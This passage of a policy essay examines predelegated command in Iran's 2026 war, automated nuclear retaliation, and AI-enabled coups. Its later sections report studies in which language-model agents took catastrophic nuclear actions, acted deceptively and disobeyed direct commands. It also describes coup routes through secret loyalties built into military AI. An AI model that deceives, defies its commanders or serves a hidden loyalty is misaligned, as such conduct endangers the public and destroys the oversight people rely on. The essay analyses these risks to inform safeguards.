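On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on "general instructions" received in advance. The interviewer pressed him about an attack on Oman, which had recently hosted Iran's nuclear talks with the United States. According to the Associated Press' *Who holds the reins of power in Iran*, Araghchi replied, "What happened in Oman was not our choice," and said the government had already told the forces to choose their targets carefully.

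In a televised address on 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries and said that the armed forces, having lost their commanders, had "acted on their own authority". The Star (2026) reports that he blamed "fire at will" instructions. He also announced that an interim leadership council had decided to stop attacks on neighbours unless they attacked Iran first. But Iranian missiles and drones continued to hit Gulf states as he spoke and through the night. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) presents this as a sign that the political leaders did not fully command the armed forces.

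If Araghchi and Pezeshkian were right, local officers used their delegated authority in ways the government did not want. The 4 March attack on Turkey, a NATO member, could be another example. Aarabi saw a possible breakdown of command in what he called increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf.

The Middle East Forum's article disputes this account. On the first day, Iran sent nearly 350 missiles and drones towards the UAE and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. The article argues that leaderless units acting on impulse would have launched scattered attacks, so these must have followed a plan. Before the war, Iran's leaders had also threatened to spread any conflict across the region.

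This is good evidence that somebody in authority decided in advance to attack the Gulf states, but it does not show that somebody in Tehran was directing the launches on 28 February. Advance instructions can include a list of targets, and dozens of separate units working from one list could have produced the same salvo. Araghchi's account of "general instructions" would fit this explanation, although it undercuts Pezeshkian's claim that the forces had acted on their own.

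Araghchi and Pezeshkian also had a reason to blame the soldiers. Iran had bombed countries with which it wanted to maintain relations, and by saying that isolated units chose the targets, they could apologise without admitting to a policy. Araghchi's answer about Oman was not quite consistent, because if the government could tell its units to be careful, it was still in contact with at least some of them.

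The events after Pezeshkian's apology suggest that the resistance came from the top. After the president's address, General Abolfazl Shekarchi, a spokesman for the armed forces, defended the attacks, saying that Iran had not hit countries that had refused to help the Americans. Mahroug reports that Ahmad Vahidi, the Guards' new commander, and Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, the head of the judiciary, then forced Pezeshkian into line. Mohseni-Ejei sat on the interim council in whose name Pezeshkian had spoken. The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026) reports that the president said the next day that Iran's enemies had misinterpreted him.

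A captain who kept firing on 7 March was therefore not clearly disobeying an order, because the president had announced one policy and the captain's own commander supported another. The exception for countries that attacked Iran gave officers more discretion, since American forces had bases across the Gulf and an officer could treat any host country as a party to the war.

Later reports also point to senior commanders. Reuters' sources said in early March that the Guards were involved in every major decision and that Vahidi attended every high-level meeting. In April, according to media opposed to the regime, Pezeshkian complained that Vahidi and another general, Ali Abdollahi, had escalated the attacks on Gulf states "unilaterally". Both men worked at the top of the command, so the complaint was about senior generals ignoring the president rather than provincial officers disobeying orders.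 Most likely, the Guards' leaders wanted a regional war and had prepared for one, while local units chose the timing and some of the targets. A unit may have gone too far in Oman's case, but the only evidence is a statement by a minister who had to repair relations with Oman.

### The order to stop

The April ceasefire is a better test of recall than Pezeshkian's speech, because the order came from the only person entitled to give it. President Trump announced a two-week truce on the evening of 7 April, Washington time. About two hours later, Iranian state television read a statement telling all military branches to follow the order of the supreme leader, by then Mojtaba Khamenei, and "cease their fire". Iran International's *Iran's supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026) had reported the statement by 01:14 GMT on 8 April.

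The firing did not stop at once. Arab News' *UAE, Kuwait face Iranian missile barrage hours after truce takes effect* (2026) reports that at least 28 drones attacked Kuwait from 05:00 GMT, nearly four hours after the truce began, and damaged oil, power and desalination plants. The UAE reported more missiles and drones on 8 April than on the day before, although some may have arrived before the truce. The change is clear over a longer period. The averages in this table use totals from Cicurel and colleagues.

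| Period | Missiles and drones launched | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| From 28 February to the ceasefire | About 7,225 | About 185 |
| First two days of the ceasefire | 169 | About 85 |
| The rest of the period to 22 April | 34 | Fewer than 3 |

Hegseth blamed broken communications for the delay. The Daily Herald quotes his advice that Iran's leaders "find a way to get the carrier pigeon to their troops" in remote places. He had a motive to say this, since he was claiming to have destroyed Iran's command network, but the explanation is plausible for some units.

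Other evidence suggests that senior commanders chose to keep firing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iranian fire stopped for a time after the truce was announced and then seemed to start again. Units that had not heard about the truce would have had no reason to pause, although the lull may have been an ordinary gap between salvos. An attack on an oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island that day could also have provoked a response. ACLED, which records armed conflicts, describes a coordinated attack on Saudi oil facilities as the largest of its kind in the war. The attack cut Saudi production by 600,000 barrels a day. According to ACLED, Iran justified its attacks mainly by citing Israel's continued fighting against Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, and was making a last attempt to extend the truce to the whole region.

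The New Arab's *Mapping the attacks on the Gulf since the US-Iran ceasefire* (2026) reports that Iran denied launching the strikes and accused Israel, without evidence, of staging them. This denial does little to settle whether Iran's leaders ordered the strikes in breach of the truce or had lost control of their units, since they would have wanted to hide either.

The forces stopped within days, whatever caused the delay. Modern Diplomacy's article had argued that nobody would be able to recall a military built to fight without its leaders. The April truce is strong evidence against that claim, at least for a force that still has a recognised leader and a working television service. Broadcasting the order let units hear it even if their military links were down, but anyone who controlled the studio could have sent a false one. Mojtaba Khamenei has avoided audio and video since he took office,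 so Iranian officers obeyed a text that somebody else read out, whereas Major Remer changed sides in 1944 after hearing Hitler's own voice on the telephone.

Iran found it harder to apply a single policy to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. On 17 April Foreign Minister Araghchi declared the strait "completely open" to commercial ships. The next day the Guards' navy attacked several vessels and announced that no ship could pass. On 22 April a Guards gunboat fired on a Greek-owned ship that had reportedly received Iran's permission to pass. The gunboat's crew may have made a mistake or not known about the permission. But the Institute for the Study of War (2026) concluded that Vahidi and people close to him may have controlled the negotiations throughout the war. On that view, the navy was obeying its commanders, and Araghchi had made a promise he could not keep.

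The later fighting is weaker evidence about whether delegated authority could be recalled. ACLED (2026) counts attacks on 4 and 5 May as Iran's first on the UAE since the truce took effect, and describes them as a response to a new American operation. In June, Iran and the United States signed an interim agreement that Mojtaba Khamenei had authorised. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by the end of that month the Guards were openly claiming strikes on Bahrain and Kuwait. The war resumed in July. A headquarters would not usually claim attacks by officers who had escaped central control.

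### From one leader to three, then to a circle of officers

Article 111 of Iran's constitution provides a fallback for the death of a supreme leader. A council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a cleric takes over until the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chooses a permanent successor. Pezeshkian, Mohseni-Ejei and the cleric Alireza Arafi filled these places after 28 February. Mahroug explains that the council could set general policy, mobilise the armed forces and declare war, under the supervision of another council made up of Khamenei's associates.

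The council formally replaced one decision-maker with three, which should have made control harder to abuse, but the Guards did not need its approval to fight because they already had their instructions and weapons. Under the weakest-path rule, requiring three people protected only the decisions that still went through the council. The council's one known attempt to restrain the Guards failed within a day, partly because its members disagreed in public.

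The Assembly of Experts chose Mojtaba Khamenei on 8 March, with 25 votes against him. Bombs had hit buildings connected with the assembly, which probably made it harder to meet, and a senior ayatollah had urged it to decide quickly. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports that Vahidi, Jafari, the former intelligence chief Hossein Taeb and the parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, pressured members to choose Mojtaba. They or their allies reportedly threatened some members and their families. All four had made careers in the Guards. If the reports are accurate, a few officers largely determined a vote that dozens of clerics should have been free to decide.

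The new leader had the same legal powers as his father but much less visible authority. He had never held public office, he was wounded, and he did not appear in public. Ali Vaez, an Iran specialist at the International Crisis Group, said in March that "the Revolutionary Guard is the state now". Vatanka (2026) judged in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* that the Guards' growing power mattered more than the choice of a successor. But American intelligence believed that Mojtaba had a prominent role in war strategy and in managing the peace talks, according to RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0*. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London research institute, suggested in Gulf News' *Inside Iran's 40-year power shift* that officials deferred to him but brought him decisions they had already made.

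By early summer, a group of military, religious and civilian figures was making the country's decisions together, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). They did not have equal influence. Pezeshkian ran the daily business of government, while Ghalibaf led the talks with the United States under the title "higher authority of the state", which does not exist in the constitution. An opposition news outlet reported in May that Pezeshkian had tried to resign because the Guards' commanders had shut him out. A news agency linked to the Guards denied it.

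In August Mojtaba Khamenei announced a series of appointments:

- On 9 August Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards in the 1980s, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council.
- On 10 August Vahidi received formal appointment as the Guards' commander, a job he had done since March.
- Abdollahi became chief of the general staff, with instructions to finish merging it with the wartime operations headquarters.
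- Taeb took charge of the Basij, the volunteer militia that helps to suppress protests.

UnHerd (2026) read these choices as a balancing act, because Abdollahi was a long-standing ally of Ghalibaf and Vahidi was a protégé of Rezaei. A leader who can divide posts between rival camps has some power over both. But the Institute for the Study of War (2026) noted that the appointments mostly confirmed months-old arrangements, and that it could not verify that Mojtaba had made them himself. Officers already in charge could have written the list and put his name to it.

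Dispersed command had helped Iran survive the war, but afterwards it strengthened its central command by merging the two headquarters. Ali Khamenei had separated them in 2016, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks that Iran rejoined them to improve coordination and speed up wartime decisions. The drawback is that an enemy can disable one headquarters more easily than two.

In April, Azizi (2026), in *Iran's Supreme Leader No Longer Reigns Supreme*, presented Mojtaba as weaker than his father had been. By December, Azizi's emphasis had changed. In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026) wrote that Mojtaba was consolidating power and that Rezaei had become his representative on war and peace. In the meantime, Mahroug had concluded that a security apparatus now kept the supreme leader as a symbol. The evidence does not show which account is right, because Mojtaba governs through written messages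 and deputies, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether he gives the orders or signs what others have decided.

For some weeks, junior officers could launch missiles without approval from Tehran, but there is no sign that any of them gained a say in national policy or kept independent control of a province. Policy passed to a small group of current and former Guards officers within days of Khamenei's death. By December, power may have been returning to one man, with those officers around him.

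### Did the fallback cause the shift?

The Guards were powerful long before February. When Ali Khamenei became supreme leader in 1989, he lacked his predecessor's religious rank, and Mahroug argues that he relied on the Guards and the security services to make up for it. The Guards later acquired large construction contracts, a role in the nuclear programme and the job of suppressing unrest. On this explanation, predelegation changed little, because the Guards were already the strongest organisation in the country and would have taken over when Khamenei died even if every missile launch had needed his personal approval.

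In the June 2025 war, Israel killed between 20 and 30 senior figures, including the Guards' commander and the chief of the general staff, but Khamenei survived and remained the final authority. Being at war was therefore not enough to put the Guards in charge. The death of the one person who could overrule them seems to have mattered more, though the comparison is rough. Vaez similarly described the Guards before 2026 as the second most powerful force in the country, after the supreme leader.

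Predelegation probably contributed in a more limited way. During the eight days when Iran had no supreme leader, the Guards did not need the interim council's permission to fight. If they had needed its approval for each day's targets, Pezeshkian and his colleagues could have refused, and the Guards could have continued only by openly defying them. Instead, the council had to persuade the Guards to stop firing after they had already started.

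### Missiles, nuclear weapons and AI

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show whether it would have let provincial officers use them. Governments usually guard nuclear weapons more closely than ordinary missiles, and a mistake with them would do far more harm. Iran launched 169 missiles and drones in the first two days of the truce, and the truce survived. If even one had carried a nuclear warhead, a recall that took two days would have come too late.

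The division of forces among 31 provincial corps and dozens of missile commands also limited what any one officer could do. A commander who misjudged his instructions could fire only the weapons in his own stores, and bombing steadily reduced those. Authority over an AI system that worked for the whole government might not divide this way, because a single instruction could reach every copy of the system at once.

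Iran relied on thousands of people to carry out its launch instructions. Some may have hesitated, misheard an order or quietly declined to fire, and the launch figures would not show it. If AI systems replaced them, a government might be able to recall its forces much faster than Iran did, provided the systems accepted the recall order as genuine. But the systems might also carry out an outdated instruction everywhere, without the delays that human crews introduce.

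## Arguments and experiments on letting a machine retaliate

Iran's commanders fired under instructions their leaders had given them before the attack. In August 2019, two American writers on nuclear deterrence proposed giving instructions of that kind to a computer. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons could soon leave a president too little time to respond to a nuclear attack.

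Lowther and McGiffin start their argument from shrinking warning times. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. They quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Other new weapons fly low or change course, so radar may detect them late, and an enemy could strike the command network with them first.

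They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before it responded. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, an option they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles near Russia and China to give them equally short warning and a reason to negotiate, but the plan would fail if either country refused.

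Under the fourth remedy, the president would decide ahead of time how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI's failures were "numerous", and that a program could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as one had learned the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking time to decide, whichever remedy the country chose.

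Despite the article's title, the American system would act earlier than the Soviet one. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, waited for nuclear explosions and then for silence from the leadership. The American system would act on warning of an attack, when the president might be alive but too slow to respond. It is closer to the draft permission of 1957, which let a commander act if he judged there was no time to ask, except that a computer would take the commander's place.

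A false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983 might set off the American system. Its designers could make it wait for explosions too, but it would then lose the speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted because warning times are short. A machine meant only to retaliate after decapitation would not need to fire early.

### The case against

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Few specialists have defended the idea since, and many doubt that the United States needs such speed. Firing back within six minutes would not stop missiles already in flight, so the victims of the first strike would die whether a computer or a surviving successor gave the order. A fast launch saves missiles that the enemy would otherwise destroy on the ground and makes retaliation more certain, but forces that can survive an attack offer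 both advantages without a fast launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that strengthening such forces would also make governments less tempted to automate.

That temptation is probably strongest in a country that doubts its forces would survive. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected such countries to accept riskier kinds of automation. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that a state afraid of falling behind in AI might adopt a launch-on-warning policy, which would make every false alarm more dangerous.

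False alarms are hard to eliminate because engineers have almost no data from real nuclear wars for training or testing warning systems. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) describes a Soviet program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that fitted their suspicions. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their nuclear readiness during a NATO exercise. Keeping a person in charge of such a program helps only if that person is willing to doubt it, but people often trust computers too readily.

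An automatic system would also be easier to misuse. Under the weakest-path rule, misuse would take only the people needed to fake the trigger, who might be a single skilled hacker, because no crew could refuse to launch. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a computer weakness in their opponent's nuclear command did so.

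A government would also have trouble proving that it had such a system while keeping the system secure. Lowther and McGiffin's argument depends on deterrence, so an enemy would have to believe that the machine existed. But a government would be unlikely to reveal the code, since the enemy might find a flaw in it. It could also claim to have a system it had never built, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, and rivals would know that the claim might be false.

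The most convincing threat would come from a machine that nobody could switch off, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of interacting AI systems, and suggests limiting the systems' power to commit themselves. A living president with an off switch could call off the retaliation, but an enemy could then hope that the president would do so.

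Leaders under pressure might want automation despite these objections. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a war game of Schneider's in which some players delegated launch authority to officers at missile sites. Others feared a total breakdown of command and wanted algorithms to decide whether to retaliate, which Schneider found more unsettling. The game is short and stressful, and the players rarely explained how anyone could build such a system before the crisis ended. Still, players chose full automation surprisingly often. Full automation goes further than Perimeter, which, as Yarynich described it, left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

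### Would an automatic threat be believed?

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz tested public and political reactions to an automatic nuclear threat in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

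In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support British participation in the strikes.

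The first survey gave 800 members of the public one version each. The second did the same with about 1,060 people but dropped the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, because a real system might include an override. The third used this milder wording with 117 members of parliament, who read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
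|---|---|---|---|
| Did Russia seem more likely to carry out the threat? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Were people less willing to cross Putin's line? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did a mistaken launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The public found the automatic threat both more credible and more dangerous, by similar amounts. In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9% when he would decide whether to retaliate. Automation did not significantly increase how threatening people found Russia or how much they supported military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any nuclear threat, automatic or not, had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

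The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they thought Russia about equally likely to launch in either case, yet fewer of them would cross the line when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automatic system, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive them for yielding to one. Chance could also explain the difference, since nine percentage points among 117 MPs is a net shift of about ten people.

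When asked earlier about a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, the MPs had put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. Most of the rise to 39.1% therefore came from stating the nuclear threat openly, and automation added almost nothing.

The experiments are probably less relevant to the American proposal because they concern a machine that protects an invasion, whereas a dead hand responds to a nuclear attack on its own country. Most people already believe that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack, so automating the response would add less credibility. Automation might matter more where an enemy expects the survivors to save themselves by doing nothing, which is the worry that 38 North's analysts attributed to Kim Jong Un.

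The participants also knew from the story that the system was real and switched on. In a real crisis, a government would have to judge this from intelligence and public statements, and it might conclude that Putin was bluffing. The surveys measured what people believed they would support while reading about a crisis that posed no risk to them. They are reasonable evidence that automation can change perceptions, but they cannot show that an automatic system would work or that a frightened cabinet would yield to it.

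### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since tested how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises. No nuclear-armed state has announced that it lets such a model decide on a launch, but armed forces already use the models for other work. The models can also read reports and recommend actions, which is part of what Lowther and McGiffin wanted from a machine.

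*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt five times to eight models, for a total of 380,560 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have since released more capable models than the ones tested.

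In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Every model chose a nuclear attack in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The two nuclear options together made up 8% of ERNIE's answers and 23% of GLM's.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the prompts (42% for DeepSeek) a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A retaliation system that behaved this way could launch on one run and not on the next, given the same evidence. Consistency alone would not make such a system safe, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

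A designer might run five copies of a model and launch only if all five agreed. That would filter out some random variation, but the copies would share any error built into the model, much as Liquid's signers all relied on the same faulty check.

Small changes to the scenario also affected some models' answers. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country in charge made a larger difference. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, which the models often cited, but the experiment could not separate doctrine from bias.

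In a King's College London study, AI models led opposing states through many rounds of simulated crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Jensen and colleagues report that a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

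Much of the difference between 95% and less than 2% probably comes from how the tests were designed. A long contest gives each side many chances to use a nuclear weapon, and one use is enough to count, whereas each answer in the benchmark was a single recommendation, and every answer counted. An automatic retaliation system would operate in a different situation from both tests, in which the enemy appears to have used nuclear weapons already.

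Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so their results cannot show whether the models are more warlike than people. They also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested. A real dead-hand system might not contain a language model, since sensors and fixed rules were enough for Perimeter. These simulations are a reason for caution about letting current models advise on a launch, but they do not show how often a deployed system would fire.

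### When permission is refused or nobody answers

A dead-hand machine must hold fire while anyone entitled to forbid a launch is alive, and act once they are all dead. Most crisis simulations cannot test this, because they give the model authority from the start. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, came closer. They ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models, acting as independent agents, could take a catastrophic action such as a nuclear strike. The scenarios made it hard for an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest at once, but nobody told the agents to misbehave. Some took the catastrophic action, and some were deceptive. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous.

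Xu and colleagues then took away the agent's authority to act on its own. Its requests for permission were refused or went unanswered. The experiments showed that agents can break their instructions and disobey a direct command from a superior.

Refusing an agent permission to act tests something different from not answering it. An agent that acts after a refusal is defying a commander who is plainly alive. An agent that acts after silence might be doing what a dead-hand system is for, but only if somebody has authorised it to act when nobody answers. Without that authority, it has taken command for itself by assuming that silence means the commander is dead.

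Developers of ordinary AI agents treat this second behaviour as a fault. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that automatically generates safety tests, marks an agent as unsafe if it takes silence or a pending request as consent. Its tests are not about nuclear weapons. Its developers analysed 32 failures involving autonomy and authority. They attributed 26 to weak reasoning about authority and only four to pressure from an attacker.

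A government that wanted an AI dead hand would therefore have to make an exception to a rule that makes sense almost everywhere else. It could do this by predelegation, giving the agent written authority that takes effect when its commanders are gone. The agent would then need to tell a dead commander from a broken link, which is a problem with no general solution for networked computers either. The researcher decides whether the commander is dead in a text simulation, but an agent on a battlefield would have to infer this from damaged sensors and communication lines that an enemy might have cut on purpose.

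All 12 models in the *Nuclear Deployed* experiments have been superseded, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would disobey. But because stronger reasoning often made the problem worse, there is no reason to assume that newer models are free of it.

### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues report that by August 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven were the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. But Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January that Russia had made no such pledge. They and Jensen's group may differ on how firm a statement must be to count. Of the remaining two states, Israel and North Korea, the latter passed a law in 2022 that instead provides for automatic strikes.

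According to Lawfare, President Trump is not known to have withdrawn from the understanding that Biden reached with Xi in November 2024. The understanding is informal, and Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding treaty that more nuclear states would join and write into their own laws. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

These promises are limited in scope. Chris McGuire, a former American official, explained in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the restriction the United States had in mind applies to the decision to use the weapons and allows AI elsewhere in the command system, including in early warning. A person could therefore make the final decision based on a machine's assessment that an attack had begun and that the leaders were dead. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments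 have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account.

As their supporters describe them, none of these commitments covers a case in which no authorised human survives. If a person must approve each launch at the time, nobody could retaliate in that case, and the system would be fail-safe. Such a requirement is the most natural reading of McGuire's remark that "pressing the button must stay with the president", although a lawful successor would count as president. But a government could also argue that a human had kept control by choosing the conditions in advance and switching the machine on. Lowther and McGiffin's system would count as human control in this sense, since the president would have approved every response it could select.

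The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify who the human is. A Perimeter crew of three junior officers would satisfy it, and so would a single officer with a button. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates ask every nuclear state to adopt a two-person rule for any decision about using nuclear force, because humans are fallible too. If governments applied that rule to their fallbacks, neither a machine nor a lone survivor could launch, but governments would have to accept being unable to retaliate if an attack left only one authorised person alive.

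## Fallbacks for quorums that control government AI

A two-person rule for fallbacks would matter more for an AI force than for nuclear weapons, because a lone survivor who inherited an obedient army of machines might be able to use it without anyone's help. Launching missiles would still require officers to turn their keys.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described the wider danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. They observe that even dictators need other people to carry the weapons, run the ministries and keep the economy going. In mature democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. A general who wants to seize power therefore struggles to recruit anyone, but machines that obeyed one person would remove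 that obstacle.

A plotter would need to automate only part of the army to stage a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions, enough to keep other forces from intervening. A leader who controlled an automated force of equivalent strength could act without persuading any soldiers.

Forethought describes three routes to such a coup. A leader could openly demand machines that put his orders first. An executive at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into the machines, which would pass it on to later AI systems they helped design. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack the army's machines or plan a takeover. A fallback is most relevant to the first route, because it settles in advance whom the machines obey after an attack. A secret loyalty would defeat any quorum, since the machines would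 only appear to wait for its approval.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival buys robots in a hurry. Its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. According to the paper, such choices are likely to get less scrutiny during a war or another emergency, and many people who might seize power are likely to be opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find themselves able to. A badly designed fallback could create that opportunity by giving an official control of the army's robots after her colleagues were killed, even if she had never thought of a coup.

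### Sharing command of a military AI

Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests either passing orders through several officials in the normal military hierarchy or requiring several high-ranking officials to approve them, possibly with a judge able to veto. The proposal does not set a number of approvers, and the rule as written does not provide for an attack that kills them.

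The two arrangements would fail in different ways. If orders pass through a hierarchy, deputies replace officers who die, much as in an ordinary army. But the officials at the top may all die together, and one of their deputies may inherit power that nobody meant a single deputy to hold. If several senior officials must approve each order, losing enough of them blocks every order.

Whoever writes a rule giving a judge a veto must also decide whether her silence counts as approval or refusal. If an order takes effect unless she objects within an hour, killing her or cutting her telephone line removes the check. If an order instead requires her consent, her death stops every order.

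Other parts of the plan depend less on particular people staying alive. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law, to refuse to help anyone bypass security controls or insert secret loyalties, and to leave logs for others to review. It also wants armed forces to develop their AI with systems from several independent suppliers, so one corrupted supplier cannot control the whole force. These protections could outlast a decapitation, provided the survivors cannot remove them.

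### Crews that may refuse, and machines built to

The weakest-path rule leaves out the people who carry out a command, but they can be added, as in this nuclear example. Suppose a lone successor wants to misuse an American squadron of fifty land-based missiles. Two crews of two officers have to turn their keys, so she needs four officers who are either accomplices or convinced that her order is lawful, which brings the total to five people. If software replaced the crews and obeyed any order with a valid code, the total would fall to one.

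Five overstates the protection. Human refusal is still worth having, but nobody can rely on it, because military crews train to carry out orders that look genuine. Hoffman expected the officers in the Perimeter bunker to press the button, and in Berlin in 1944, Major Remer's men sealed off the government quarter in response to a forged alarm.

For that reason, some of the protection might be better built into a machine. An AI that received Remer's orders could have checked them with Hitler's headquarters, the radio service and every official on a list, over separate channels, before moving any vehicles. It could also require a cryptographic signature from each approver and copy every order to an archive that the new commander could not alter. Most of the German district commanders waited to see which side would win, but an AI has no career to protect, so its designers could make it refuse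 unlawful orders whichever side was winning.

Forethought wants autonomous military systems to make such judgements and sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists that it is legal. Its April 2025 paper described existing military AI as built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Forethought also expected armed forces to resist the change, since commanders may not want weapons that dispute orders in battle. In addition, a leader could have a capable AI adviser write a legal case that the systems would accept.

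The law may also be unclear about who is in charge. If a Speaker and a secretary of state both claimed the presidency, an AI could refuse both and be unable to act, or choose between them and so pick the president. A signature proves that somebody used an official's key, but not that the official acted freely, and a missing signature does not prove that she is dead.

Copies of one model could also all make the same mistake. Imagine a coup that needs 20 units to obey, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, all 20 obey about 12 per cent of the time, but if they run copies of one model and all reach the same decision, they all obey 90 per cent of the time. Both cases are simplified, because real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and Jensen and colleagues found that today's models do not always give the same answer twice.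 Even so, the risk of a shared mistake is a reason a designer might want models from several suppliers, and it would make testing a model against forged orders more important than testing any one soldier.

Records can expose a successor who lied about the trigger, although they cannot stop a strike. Exposure helps if a court or parliament can still punish her, but a successor who expected to abolish both would have little to fear from it.

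### What developers' rules require

Forethought urged AI companies to put rules against coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that are relevant to a captured or broken chain of command, although they wrote these rules mainly for commercial models.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells its model Claude to give priority to instructions from Anthropic, then from businesses that build products on Claude, then from users. It forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. The reasoning is close to Forethought's: takeovers used to need the help of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to act as a check on takeovers, as theirs once did.

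The constitution also covers cases where someone captures the hierarchy itself. Claude should accept correction and shutdown by its legitimate overseers, but not by anyone who has merely gained control of its training or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. An army that followed this fail-safe rule would stop working for a usurper but would not fight him.

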